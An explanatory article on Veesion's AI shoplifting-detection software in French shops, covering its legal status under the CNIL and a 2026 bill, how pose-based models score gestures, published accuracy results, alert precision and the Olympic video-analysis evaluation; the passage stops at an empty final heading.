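# AI shoplifting detection in French supermarkets

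## What happened in French supermarkets in February 2026?

AI shoplifting detection software analyses live footage from a shop's cameras for gestures that suggest theft, then sends staff a short clip so they can decide what to do. Shops in France have used it since about 2020. As of September 2026, no French law specifically authorised it, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, held that shops could not lawfully use it without such a law. Its use drew international attention in February 2026, when news reports about it coincided with a vote in Parliament.

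On 19 February, Farrant's Euronews article *French supermarkets are turning to AI to catch shoplifters*, which included material from the news agency AFP, reported that thousands of French supermarkets were using such software. It sends an alert when, for example, a customer puts an item into a bag or keeps touching products without scanning them. Nelson Lopes, who manages a supermarket in Montreuil, just outside Paris, said that some alerts concern ambiguous gestures, but that an alert for concealment puts the whole staff on guard. Arul Judson, another supermarket operator, said that losses had fallen by roughly half. Latifa Gharbi, a Paris pharmacist, was paying €200 a month and thought the software more than paid for itself. All three users liked the software. The only shopper quoted, a 65-year-old named Loan, did not mind it, and Farrant quoted nobody who had been wrongly suspected because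 of an alert.

On 16 February, three days before that report, the National Assembly, the lower house of the French Parliament, adopted at first reading the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants d’outils d’analyse* (2026). This bill, no. 1142 (the "shop-camera bill" from here on), would authorise shops to use the software as an experiment. It still needed the Senate's agreement, so the vote did not change the law.

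### Recording, analysing and identifying

The cameras themselves are ordinary. French law lets shops that are particularly exposed to theft film their premises with permission from the prefect, the state's representative in each département, and keep the recordings for up to a month. But hardly anyone watches the footage. In *visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants grâce à l’usage d’outils numériques*, Midy (2026), the deputy who steered the bill through the Assembly's law committee, described the typical small shop as having a screen beside the till and a shopkeeper too busy to watch it. Thibault David, who runs Veesion, the best-known supplier of the software, called shop cameras "completely useless" in TNW's *US shoplifting ‘epidemic’ sparks demand for French AI cameras* (2025).

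Cameras with this software are what the CNIL calls augmented cameras, which its *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024) defines as video devices linked to AI software that analyses their images automatically. In the French debate, people often call the use of these cameras to detect events or behaviour algorithmic video surveillance, or VSA. The choice of words is political. In the floor debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), the left-wing deputy Élisa Martin complained that the bill's supporters wrote of "automatic analysis of images" when they meant VSA.

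Staff receive alerts about suspicious gestures. *Dans ce supermarché, l’IA détecte les vols à l’étalage* (Badets, *Sud Ouest*, July 2024) describes one such alert. The manager of a Bordeaux supermarket received a phone notification that read "suspicious gesture close to the body", with a ten-second clip of a customer sliding a cheese into her coat. She had not yet stolen anything, because the theft happens only when a customer goes through the till without paying. The shop's security guard had received the same clip and could wait to see whether she took the cheese out again. Midy told the committee that most shopkeepers similarly make sure the customer pays and rarely go further.

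Some alerts are false, meaning that the person was not stealing. The Bordeaux manager, Nicolas Freby, recalled that early on the system sent an alert every time a customer put a phone back in a pocket.

Recording the woman with the cheese, analysing her movements and identifying her are three separate operations. A camera that only records stores the scene, which perhaps nobody will ever watch. Software that analyses movement classifies the gesture, hand to coat, without needing her name. Identifying her would take a further step, such as matching her face against a stored image. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects biometric data more strictly than ordinary personal data. Data are biometric if they come from technical processing of a physical or behavioural trait and allow or confirm a person's identification. In a submission to the CNIL, Veesion (2022) said that its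 product fell outside this definition and that it used no facial recognition, kept no record of identities and could not follow a particular customer, even one who had already stolen.

In a shop, the distinction is less clear, because a guard who opens the clip sees a person and, in a neighbourhood supermarket, may well know her. Martin also argued in committee that anyone who films and analyses bodies and postures is already processing biometric data. Veesion rejects this claim.

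Even the smaller step, from recording to analysis, is in dispute. The CNIL's draft position, circulated in early 2022, described a change in the "nature and scope" of video. Veesion asked the CNIL to call it a change in "uses" instead. The CNIL did not do so, and its final text of July 2022, which Midy quotes, still treats augmented cameras as different in nature from older ones.

### Six years of use before the headlines

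By February 2026, some French shops had been using the software for nearly six years, although the phrase "are turning to AI" in the Euronews headline could suggest that shops first adopted it that winter.

Three AI graduates of the École Polytechnique, an elite engineering school near Paris, founded Veesion in 2018. One of them, Benoît Koenig, told Badets that he knew about the problem of theft from relatives who owned shops in Paris. The founders spent two years developing the software. A security specialist from Bordeaux, one of their first investors, helped them work out which gestures to look for. The Carrefour Market on the rue Fondaudège, which Freby manages, was an early user. The 800-square-metre franchise has about thirty cameras and installed the software in 2020, the year it opened.

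In a submission to the CNIL dated 10 March 2022, Veesion warned that the regulator's draft could lead to companies in the sector being treated as illegal and forced to stop all their activities, with 500 jobs at stake in France. Tech.eu, which tracks start-up funding, gives the same date for the company's first large investment round, of €10 million. The CNIL kept to its view, but the shutdown Veesion had warned of did not happen, and the company went on signing up shops.

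Veesion also expanded abroad, and by mid-2024 it was earning 60 percent of its revenue outside France, according to Badets. Shops in South Africa were using its software by June 2024, according to TechCentral's *How AI is helping nab shoplifters in South Africa*. The IT integrator Axians has installed it in Dutch supermarkets, according to The Agility Effect, a magazine published by Axians's parent group, VINCI Energies. SAN's *Stores test AI-powered shoplifting prediction software* lists Ace Hardware, 7-Eleven and Grocery Outlet as American users, based on Veesion's website. A brand name on a supplier's website may refer to only a few franchisees, so the list is weak evidence of how widely those chains use the product.

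In May 2025 the company raised another €38 million. Tech.eu lists Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, among the investors, so public money went into a product whose use in shops another French public body considered unlawful. Veesion (2025) announced that it would spend the money mainly on expanding in the United States, which already provided a tenth of its revenue, and that Koenig would move there to open an office.

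On 13 February 2026, SPAR International (2026), which licenses the SPAR supermarket brand around the world, announced a partnership that lets its licensed operators buy Veesion's system. Each operator decides whether to do so. Vimal (2026), in a trade report on the deal titled *SPAR rolls out AI loss-prevention tech via Veesion partnership*, gives Koenig the title of chief executive, but Farrant and the law committee's list of witnesses both give it to David.

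### How many shops

Several counts are in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badets | July 2024 | 3,900 clients | Veesion, 25 countries |
| TNW | May 2025 | over 6,000 stores | Veesion, 25 countries |
| Veesion | June 2025 | over 5,000 stores | Veesion, 25 countries |
| Midy | January 2026 | 2,000 to 3,000 shops | all suppliers, France |
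| Farrant | February 2026 | 2,000 to 3,000 stores | Veesion, France |

The last two rows give the same range, but Midy applied it to every French shop that uses the technology, and Farrant only to Veesion's customers. Both can be right only if Veesion has nearly the whole market. More likely, it is a single estimate that has been described in two ways. It may well have come from Veesion, since Midy's committee had heard David as a witness and Farrant printed the figure in quotation marks without attributing it.

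Nobody has published an independent count. Cyrielle Chatelain, who leads the Ecologist group in the Assembly, asked Midy in committee what guaranteed that the true number was not 5,000 or 6,000, given that the use was illegal. Midy repeated the range and compared it with a total of 300,000 shops in France.

Rough arithmetic suggests that the range is at least plausible. *Veesion secures a €53-million funding and opens a U.S. subsidiary* (Baqué, 2025) puts the company's recurring revenue for 2024 at €10 million. Across 3,900 clients, that is a little over €210 a month each, which fits the €200 that Gharbi pays in Paris and the €250 that Freby pays in Bordeaux. If France still brought in 40 percent of revenue in 2025, and French shops paid about as much as foreign ones, then 2,000 to 2,400 of the 5,000 to 6,000 stores worldwide would be in France. Both assumptions are uncertain. The revenue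 and store figures probably come from Veesion as well, but they agree with prices that the two shopkeepers gave independently.

"Thousands" is fair, though it amounts to about one French shop in a hundred. "Supermarkets" is less precise, because Gharbi runs a pharmacy and Midy's figure covers shops of every kind.

Other French companies besides Veesion sell video analysis. Midy's committee also heard XXII, Wintics and Vizzia, but being invited to a parliamentary hearing does not show that they supply theft alerts to shops. In January, mind Retail (2026) reported that XXII had signed 15 retailers and shopping centres and was starting pilots with Leroy Merlin, a home-improvement chain, and Aroma-Zone, a cosmetics retailer. XXII sells them in-store analytics, roughly what Google Analytics gives website owners, so those 15 do not belong in a count of shops with gesture alerts. Midy also said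 that some French shopkeepers use facial recognition software, which he called illegal. He did not say how many, or who had sold it to them.

### Who is arguing about it

The main positions were already on paper in March 2022, when the CNIL consulted on its draft.

Shopkeepers' trade bodies want the software. PERIFEM, the trade association for large retailers, argued in its *Réponse à consultation* (2022) that existing law already allowed such uses and that a specific law would make the position more certain. The CPME, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, sent Midy's committee a written contribution. Chatelain maintained that the demand comes from the big chains behind PERIFEM, among them Carrefour, Monoprix and Casino, and that small shops could not afford a decent product. The users reporters have found include a pharmacist and the manager of a franchised supermarket, which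 does not fit that account well, but a few satisfied customers cannot show what most small shopkeepers want.

Veesion says it complies with the GDPR and performs no biometric analysis. It has the most to gain from a law that removes doubt about whether its software is legal.

The CNIL enforces data protection law in France. It can inspect organisations and order them to stop, as it did in December 2024 with six municipalities that were using video analysis software to spot offences such as illegal parking.

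La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, opposes the technology outright. The group's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) dates the start of its Technopolice campaign to three years earlier and lists the cities it was then contesting, including Marseille and Roubaix. The group first focused on street surveillance and policing, then turned to shops as the software spread. During the floor debate of 2 February 2026, a deputy cited the group and 37 other organisations as opponents.

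Both chambers of Parliament must pass a bill before it becomes law. Midy, the bill's rapporteur in the Assembly, told colleagues that the 2,000 to 3,000 shops using the tool were acting illegally and that the bill was meant to legalise the tool and set limits on it.

The Constitutional Council, which decides whether French laws comply with the Constitution, upheld the Olympic experiment, a temporary authorisation of algorithmic video surveillance at large events, in May 2023. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, hears challenges to the CNIL's decisions. Its *Nice* ruling of 30 January 2026 concerned software that the city of Nice had used to detect cars parked illegally outside schools. The law on video surveillance does not mention such analysis, and the judges held that this omission did not amount to permission. The case concerned public streets rather than shops, but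 the ruling came only 17 days before the Assembly voted.

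## How does the software turn camera footage into an alert?

An ordinary shop camera filmed the customer in Bordeaux as she slid a cheese into her coat. Before sending an alert to the manager's phone, software had to find her in the picture, measure how her arm moved and calculate whether the movement looked enough like theft. Veesion has not made public its model or the footage used to train it, so outsiders rely on the company's product pages, university research on the same problem and interviews with people who were paid to label shop footage.

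### From a video stream to a stick figure

Veesion connects a small server to the shop's video recorder. According to Veesion's *Turn your existing cameras into an early-warning system*, the server continuously analyses video from any system that supports RTSP, a standard way of sending live video over a network. Shop cameras usually produce a sharp stream for recording and a lighter one for live viewing. *Veesion review 2026* (Foster, 2026) reports that Veesion analyses the lighter one. Spot AI, a competitor of Veesion, published the review, but Foster draws on Veesion's technical documentation, which recommends at least D1 resolution (roughly 720 by 576 pixels in Europe), ten frames a second and a camera between 1.5 and 12 metres from the customer. At D1 resolution, a camembert five metres from a camera with a wide-angle lens would be less than ten pixels across.

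This may be one reason why the software concentrates on the person. Veesion's *In-store cameras* (2023) describes three components, which detect that a human is present, locate the parts of the body and recognise "objects of interest". These objects are trolleys, rucksacks, shopping bags and handbags, where someone could hide goods, but not the goods themselves. On this description, the software infers concealment mostly from where the hand goes and does not have to identify the product.

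Locating the parts of the body is pose estimation, and published research shows how it works in practice. Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security*, introduced PoseLift, a dataset made from the security footage of a real American shop. They ran the footage through three existing programs:

- YOLOv8 draws a box around each person in each frame.
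- ByteTrack links the boxes from one frame to the next and gives each person a number, so that the movements of two customers who cross in an aisle stay separate.
- HRNet marks 17 points on each body: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles.

The researchers then filled in missing poses and smoothed the movement over eight frames, about half a second. The result is a stick figure, stored as 17 pairs of coordinates per frame.

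The customer in Bordeaux would appear as a figure whose wrist moves from the shelf to the chest and stays there briefly. The figure has no fingers and doesn't show any objects. A woman putting away her phone would look nearly the same, which would explain the early false alerts in Freby's shop. The strongest model that Rashvand and colleagues tested wrongly flagged a shopper who took a phone out of a pocket and used it. It also gave suspicious scores to the same person walking past a shelf and looking at it.

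Information beyond the skeleton can help. Veesion's software also recognizes bags. Intel's *Suspicious Activity Detection*, a demonstration system for shops, combines pose detection with a vision-language model, a type of AI that can interpret pictures, to confirm that a person is concealing merchandise in a high-value area. This second check uses the image itself, where a phone looks different from a cheese.

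Analysing a gesture requires following a person from frame to frame. In PoseLift, the tracking program gives each person a number that lasts only until the program loses sight of them. Veesion says that it does not track customers, which makes sense if it means following them between visits. According to its documentation, as Foster reports it, the system cannot recognise someone who came in three days earlier.

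### The gestures on the list

In 2024 Koenig told Badets that the cameras in Bordeaux were set to detect, for example, people slipping an item into a bag or clothing, removing packaging, or taking many items in quick succession. By August 2026, according to Foster, Veesion's documentation listed eleven types of gesture.

| Group | Gesture | Can the shop switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Concealment | No |
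| Body | Gesture close to the body | Yes |
| Bag | Personal bag | No |
| Bag | Backpack | No |
| Bag | Suspicious bag | Yes |
| Bag | Baby stroller | Yes |
| Bag | Shopping bag | Yes |
| Other | Shelf sweeping: taking products four or more times in a row and putting them quickly into a bag | Yes |
| Other | Consuming products in the shop | Yes |
| Other | Removing packaging | Yes |
| Other | Slightly suspicious: too unclear to classify | Yes |

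The notification about the cheese matches one of the optional categories, "gesture close to the body". If the categories worked the same way in 2024, a shop that had switched this one off might not have received the clip.

Shops switch off detection of gestures that are normal in their aisles. Veesion advises doing this where customers bring their own bags. *The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) describes a supermarket manager who had the same problem with a French supplier. The manager was getting an alert every thirty seconds on the ground floor and every minute on the floor above, and so asked the supplier to remove the alerts for shopping bags.

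The list also leaves out some kinds of theft. According to Veesion's documentation, an item carried out in plain view will not trigger an alert, and the software cannot analyse a theft by someone with their back to the camera. It does not read glances or facial expressions either. Freby told Badets about a man who printed €3 barcodes at home and stuck them on €30 bottles of wine. He had done it eleven times before Freby caught him. He made no suspicious gesture for the software to detect. Freby worked it out from the stock count, which showed too few bottles of an expensive wine and too many of a cheap one.

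### Training on labelled clips

People usually define suspicious movements for the software by labelling short video clips, for instance as theft, suspicious or normal. A training program runs each clip through the model, compares the model's score with the label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer together. After many rounds, the model should give high scores to new clips that resemble the labelled thefts. Veesion says its developers used "millions of examples" of suspicious gestures, but does not say how many were actual thefts.

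Shop staff also help label footage. The app asks them to "qualify" each alert, and Veesion uses their answers to improve the software. Staff can judge only the clips they receive, so a theft that triggers no alert goes unlabeled unless somebody discovers it another way and reports it.

University researchers have far less data to work with. Thefts are rare, and most earlier datasets used actors. The PoseLift dataset contains 155 videos from six cameras, a little over an hour in total, and 43 of the videos show a theft. Trained annotators went through the footage frame by frame and marked 1,500 frames as theft. At 15 frames a second, that is a little over two seconds per theft, which is about all the movement a system can analyze if it reacts to the act of concealment.

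Because 43 thefts are too few to learn from, the researchers trained their models only on normal shopping (53,353 frames of people walking, browsing and picking things up) and treated theft as a departure from it. They used the theft labels only to test the trained models.

In *Shopformer* (2025), Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues built a model specifically for this task. It works in two stages. In the first, a network learns to compress a sequence of stick figures into a short code and to rebuild the figures from it. This network treats the body as a graph, with joints as points and limbs as the lines between them, so that it processes the movement of a wrist together with that of the elbow. In the second stage, a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, takes the code and tries to reproduce it. The suspicion score is the reconstruction error:

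error = average of (original value − reconstructed value)²

Because the model trained only on normal shopping, it reproduces normal shopping fairly accurately, and the error stays small. A hand pushing something into a waistband should be harder to reproduce and give a larger error. But a large error means only that a movement is unusual, so a customer kneeling to tie a shoelace could also produce one.

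### How well the published models score

Shopformer reached an AUC-ROC of 69.15 percent on PoseLift's test footage, which contains 2,221 normal frames and 1,500 theft frames. This means that if one theft frame and one normal frame are picked at random, the model rates the theft frame as more suspicious about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The equal error rate was 0.38, so at the setting where both error rates are equal, the model misses 38 percent of theft frames and flags 38 percent of normal ones. These figures describe single frames from a test set in which about 40 percent of frames show theft, so they cannot be converted directly into the share of false alerts in a shop.

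Even the 69 percent score is probably too high. Rashvand and colleagues tried many versions of the model, which scored between 61 and 69 percent, and reported the best. The paper describes no separate footage for choosing among them. Shopformer scored only 1.7 points higher than STG-NF, an older model for detecting unusual movement in general. That gap is much smaller than the one between Shopformer's best and worst versions.

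Shopformer scored 44 percent on AUC-PR, and STG-NF scored 84 percent. AUC-PR summarises a model's precision as it catches more of the thefts. Guessing would score about 40 percent, because theft frames make up 40 percent of the test. The claim that Shopformer outperforms the earlier models therefore depends on which measure is used.

*From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection in Real-world Retail* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger dataset from the same university, with nearly 20 million frames of normal shopping collected over ten days. The researchers tested their models on 53 real thefts from two years of a shop's security footage and on 898 thefts that researchers had acted out in front of 15 shelves. STG-NF scored 87 percent on the acted thefts and 63 percent on the real ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to differences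 in cameras, layout and shoppers' behaviour. A demonstration in which a salesperson acts out a theft is a poor guide to how many real thieves a system will detect.

The extra footage of normal shopping made little difference on its own. When the researchers trained STG-NF on PoseLift's single hour instead, it scored 61 percent on the same real thefts, so about 370 times as many normal frames added less than two points. Veesion claims on its product page that its software becomes more reliable as it collects more data. That may still be true of labelled thefts, which Veesion has and these researchers mostly lack.

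Regular retraining was more useful. Shops move their shelves and cameras, and customers' habits change. Yao and colleagues updated their models once or twice a day with recent footage that the models had scored as normal, mixed with some staged thefts. The updated models beat those left unchanged in 91.6 percent of comparisons.

Veesion could be well ahead of all this, since thousands of shops use its software, it has years of feedback from their staff, and its model also recognises bags. But without a published test on real thefts, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is ahead, or by how much.

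### Where to set the threshold

A score is not yet an alert. The software also needs a threshold, the score above which it sends a clip.

If the supplier lowers the threshold, the software catches more quick or half-hidden thefts, such as a cheese slipped behind a coat flap, but it also flags more people who are putting away a phone or adjusting a scarf. Raising the threshold sends staff fewer pointless clips, but more thieves leave without setting off an alert. As long as some honest movements score higher than some thefts, no threshold can remove both kinds of mistake, and doing so would require a model that separates them better.

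The choice of threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. The shop pays for a missed theft. A false alert takes up staff time and can lead to an unpleasant encounter for a customer at the till. Staff who receive too many false alerts may also stop opening alerts, and then a lower threshold catches no extra thefts.

Yao and colleagues built this concern into their method for choosing a threshold. The standard formula in their field, the F1 score, combines precision with recall, the share of thefts that the model catches. It takes no account of how many honest movements the model correctly leaves alone. They therefore added specificity, the share of normal frames that go unflagged, and looked for the threshold with the highest value of

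H = 3 / (1/P + 1/R + 1/S)

where P is precision, R is recall and S is specificity. H drops sharply if any of the three is poor, so a threshold that catches every thief by flagging every customer gets a bad result. The researchers also tried resetting the threshold after each round of retraining. Detection improved slightly, but the rate of false alarms swung up and down so much that they preferred to leave the threshold fixed.

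Veesion does not publish its threshold. According to Foster, shops can choose between presets called Essential, Moderate and Maximum or adjust each camera separately. Each user can also filter alerts by level of suspicion, which works much like raising the threshold for that user.

### What staff receive

The alert usually reaches staff in under 30 seconds, with a median of about 18, according to the Veesion documentation that Foster cites. By then the customer has probably moved on to another aisle. Staff see a short, sped-up clip and can request a longer one. No alarm sounds in the shop, so nobody responds unless a staff member is free to look at a screen.

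In Bordeaux in 2024, the notification came through the messaging service Telegram. Veesion now has its own app for phones and web browsers, and alerts can also appear on a computer or a cash register. An owner can give managers, guards and other employees different levels of access. Users can pause alerts for up to eight hours.

The shop decides what to do about the customer, not the software. Freby told Badets that his shop makes people pay for what they have taken. It calls the police if the loss is large, the person has stolen before or a confrontation at the till becomes aggressive.

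### Where the clips are kept

The shop's recorder keeps the full footage, and Veesion stores separate copies of the clips it sends. The company says it deletes these copies automatically after 30 days, or sooner if the shop asks. Its documentation advises users to download anything important before then. Automatic deletion does not remove clips saved on a guard's phone.

Veesion's product page gives the clips' location only as "our servers". Foster found no country or hosting arrangement named in Veesion's public documentation. When the Bordeaux shop was using Telegram, its clips also passed through Telegram's systems.

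NDTV's *This AI Tech Catches Shoplifters Before They Even Steal Anything* (2025) repeated Veesion's claim that its system can pinpoint potential shoplifters without storing personal data. This is hard to reconcile with a 30-day archive of clips in which staff are meant to recognise a customer. Under the GDPR, footage of a recognisable person is personal data, even if nobody knows their name. The claim is more plausible if it means that Veesion keeps no register of names or faces.

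It is less clear what happens to footage used for training. Veesion says it uses data only to provide its service, but it also says staff feedback on alerts improves the software, so it apparently considers improvement part of the service. Its published 30-day rule covers alerts and does not specify how long clips are kept once they are used for training.

### Who else watches

In July 2024, La Quadrature du Net published an article on Veesion titled "vraie illégalité, faux algorithmes" (real illegality, fake algorithms). According to a machine-translated summary of the group's case, reposted in Spread the Information's *Big Brother* (2024), Veesion had moved its "near real time" image analysis to Madagascar. If so, someone there might have seen the cheese clip before the manager did.

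The most detailed evidence comes from Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, who interviewed people in Madagascar who labelled footage for a French start-up, under the pseudonym AIView. AIView was founded in 2018, had about 50 employees in 2022 and added theft detection to shops' existing cameras. The description fits Veesion, although the researchers do not name the company. AIView used four labelling companies, three in Madagascar and one in Indonesia.

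The workers received clips of six to eight seconds and labelled them. They worked in shifts that covered nights and weekends, and one said they had less than a minute to spot a theft. Another described two tasks, checking "real time videos" behind alerts and labelling stored videos at a slower pace. A third explained that if a child broke a bottle, labelling the clip as suspicious would send an alert to the supermarket's staff. The researchers concluded that the workers were acting as remote security guards, and suspected that the algorithm only detected human figures while people did the rest of the work.

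The three accounts are specific and support one another, but the evidence is limited. The researchers spoke to only seven workers on the shoplifting project, in 2021 and early 2022, when such software was still new in shops. The accounts are good evidence that people checked live clips at that time, but weaker evidence that the algorithm could not recognise gestures, because workers who see only the clips sent to them cannot tell how the software selected those clips.

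Later reporting connects Veesion to Madagascar by name. In the Pulitzer Center's *Workplace Surveillance* (2025), the journalist Clém Pouré describes meeting Malagasy annotators who had worked on Veesion's software and obtaining the CNIL's opinions and inspection reports on the company. Pouré does not specify whether the annotators checked live alerts or prepared training data.

According to Foster, Veesion has stated publicly that annotation is done on anonymised video. That could well be true of training footage, but the clips that staff receive cannot be anonymised, because a guard has to recognise the customer. If people outside the shop check live alerts, they must see either the same clip or a blurred copy. One worker in the study described seeing families, old people and couples, which suggests that the images were fairly clear, at least in 2021.

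The delay before an alert arrives does not show whether a person checked the footage first. Eighteen seconds would be enough for someone to glance at a short clip, but the system that Yao and colleagues built took about 20 seconds with no human involved.

Cost would not rule out human checking either. Veesion reports about 100,000 suspicious gestures a month worldwide. Checking each for one minute would take about 1,700 hours, roughly the work of ten full-time employees, or more if reviewers also had to discard many clips that never reached a shop. The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech’s AI ambitions* reports that most data workers surveyed there earned between €96 and €126 a month, about half what a single French shop pays Veesion.

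The phrase "fake algorithms" therefore overstates the evidence. Software that scores gestures exists, and universities have published how their versions work. Those versions had modest results on real thefts, so a young company might have wanted people to check its alerts. Veesion's public documentation does not make clear whether anyone in Madagascar still does so.

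## How often is an alert right?

Precision is the share of alerts that concern real thefts. A guard who has just received a clip needs this figure to judge how likely it is that the customer is stealing. Precision depends on how common theft is, as well as on the software's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Sensitivity, which the university papers call recall, is the share of thefts that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of honest visits that trigger one.

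### Why rare thefts mean many false alerts

Take a shop with 1,000 visits, ten of which involve a theft. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real shop. Suppose the software catches 80 percent of the thefts and flags 2 percent of the honest visits. It then sends 8 true alerts and, from the 990 honest visits, about 20 false ones:

precision = true alerts / all alerts = 8 / (8 + 20) ≈ 29 percent

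About seven in ten alerts concern someone who was not stealing, even though the software classified nearly 98 percent of the visits correctly. Only 1 percent of the visits involved theft, so software that never sent an alert would classify 99 percent correctly. A claim of "98 percent accuracy" therefore does little to show that the alerts are reliable.

| Thefts per 1,000 visits | Thefts caught | Honest visits flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
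|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| 10 | 100% | 2% | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| 10 | 80% | 0.5% | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 50 | 80% | 2% | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent would more than double precision, while catching every thief would raise it by only five points. There are 99 honest visits for every theft, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. The same software could have a precision of 68 percent in a shop with a lot of theft and 4 percent in one with little, so a supplier can't accurately quote a single figure for all its customers.

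The false-positive rate matters more to an honest customer. Someone who shops once a week can expect about one false alert a year if the rate is 2 percent, and about one every four years if it is 0.5 percent.

### Figures from real shops

The figure closest to precision comes from Veesion, which sells the software. According to SAN, Koenig told Business Insider that more than 85 percent of alerts at client businesses were considered relevant. SAN doesn't explain how this was measured. Shop staff probably made the judgments, since Veesion's app asks them to classify each alert. But a relevant alert doesn't always mean a theft. A clip of a customer putting a cheese in her coat is relevant to a guard even if she later takes it out and pays.

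If the precision really were 85 percent, a shop like the one in the first row of the table would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14 percent, or one false alert for every 700 honest visits. A high threshold could achieve that, but the system would miss more thefts. Veesion's own total also suggests that alerts are few, since 100,000 suspicious gestures a month across 5,000 to 6,000 shops is less than one per shop per day. But some years ago, before the shop switched off alerts for shopping bags, the supermarket manager in the study by Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli was getting an alert every thirty seconds on one floor. Veesion's total may also include only gestures that somebody has confirmed, in which case there would be more alerts.

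There is even less evidence on sensitivity, the share of thefts that the system detects. Veesion states that security guards detect only 5 percent of thefts and that AI detects "up to 10 times more suspicious gestures". The first figure is for thefts and the second is for gestures, so multiplying them does not give a detection rate of 50 percent. The 5 percent figure is also doubtful, because it depends on the number of unnoticed thefts, which nobody can count.

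The CNIL, which has inspected the company, found that it lacked "sufficiently convincing evidence" that the benefit to shopkeepers could justify the drawbacks of "the large number of false alerts". Chatelain, Regol and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *Amendement N° 11*, a rejected amendment to the shop-camera bill. These deputies oppose the software, and the passage gives no number. But the judgement comes from a public body with access to inspection reports, and it is hard to reconcile with a precision of 85 percent. When Veesion put its case to the CNIL in March 2022, it cited a survey showing public support for smart cameras but gave no error rate.

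University researchers have published full results, though for their own models. The best model tested by Yao and colleagues scored 87 percent on AUC-PR, which summarises precision across thresholds, when tested on staged thefts, but all three models scored between 35 and 38 percent on the 53 real thefts. Random guessing would have scored about 44 percent, because theft frames made up 44 percent of that test. Many of the frames the models rated most suspicious must therefore have shown people shopping normally. Precision would be even lower in a working shop, where theft takes up far less of the footage.

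Even a better model would be hard to test on only 53 thefts. If it caught 42 of them, or 79 percent, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 88 percent. The shop's own security team also supplied the recordings, so the test leaves out thefts that nobody noticed.

Nobody independent has published a comparable test of Veesion's software or of a rival product in French shops. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of 28 January 2026, Midy told the law committee that he had learned how the tools work from the shopkeepers who use them and the French companies that make them.

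### What the Olympic evaluation found

France has one detailed public evaluation of algorithmic video surveillance, but it covers stations, streets and stadiums rather than supermarkets. The law behind the Olympic experiment required the evaluation, which appeared as the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025). The Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events between April and December 2024, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. Wintics supplied the software in and around Paris, and Videtics in Cannes.

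A decree limited the software to eight types of event, all listed in *Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026). Before each deployment, staff marked the area to watch on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. Each operator then used its own criteria to classify its alerts as correct or false.

In the table, the RATP's counts cover the Olympic Games, the police's cover the Paralympics, and the SNCF's cover 56 days of use at six events.

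| Event | Correct alerts | Precision | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP 1,222 of 1,546; SNCF 660 of 893 | 79%; 74% | People standing just outside the area, reflections, animals, branches |
| Crowd too dense | RATP 305 of 346; police 359 of 401 | 88%; 90% | Miscounting tightly packed people |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Police 21 of 21 | 100% | Right and wrong directions swapped at a marathon in Cannes |
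| Abandoned object | RATP 42 of 193; SNCF 206 of 629 | 22%; 33% | Benches, puddles, people sitting still |
| Sudden crowd movement | Police 2 of 2 | Too few to judge | Groups walking calmly the same way |
| Fire | Police 4 of 7 | Too few to judge | Vehicle lights, illuminated signs |
| Weapon | No count (Cannes only) | Unknown | Outstretched arms, bag straps, pushchairs |
| Person on the ground after a fall | No count | Unknown | Objects of similar size, the pavement |

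The SNCF's counts are rough. It also reported that more than 80 percent of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. Combined with its figures for abandoned objects, that would mean there were more correct intrusion alerts during the Games alone than the 660 it counted over all 56 days.

The software did best on mostly geometric tasks, such as detecting whether a person was inside an area outlined on the picture. Recognising an abandoned suitcase also required detecting whether its owner was nearby, and the software often failed when the owner was sitting down, partly hidden or wearing clothes the colour of the floor. It sometimes mistook homeless people sitting still for abandoned objects. The police gave up on using it to detect falls after the first trials because it could not distinguish a person from any object of similar size.

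Some of the good results are also partly due to the settings. Operators often chose high thresholds to reduce false alerts for their staff. The RATP set the speed threshold for crowd-movement alerts so high that it received none during the Olympics.

The number of events the software missed is mostly unknown, because people would have had to watch all the footage and compare it with the alerts, which the operators rarely did. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, the software detected two police patrols inside a closed area. The police checked whether it had missed any other patrols only after the committee asked, and found that it had not. The committee would also have liked staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag behind, to see whether the software raised an alert.

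Many correct alerts were useless. For example, maintenance workers on the tracks correctly triggered intrusion alerts that nobody needed. The Comité d’évaluation therefore distinguishes technical false positives, where the software gets the scene wrong, from operational ones, where it gets the scene right but nobody needs to act. Of the RATP's 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, only 14 mattered to the people running the network. Of the SNCF's 270 alerts about abandoned objects in the same period, 102 were correct, but 81 of those concerned cleaning equipment.

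In Cannes, the system produced too many alarms, with 37,194 during the film festival. Staff handled 25,639 of them, left nearly a third unhandled, and never needed to send anyone to the scene. Later trials went better, after the city chose more suitable cameras and raised the alarm thresholds.

### What carries over to shops

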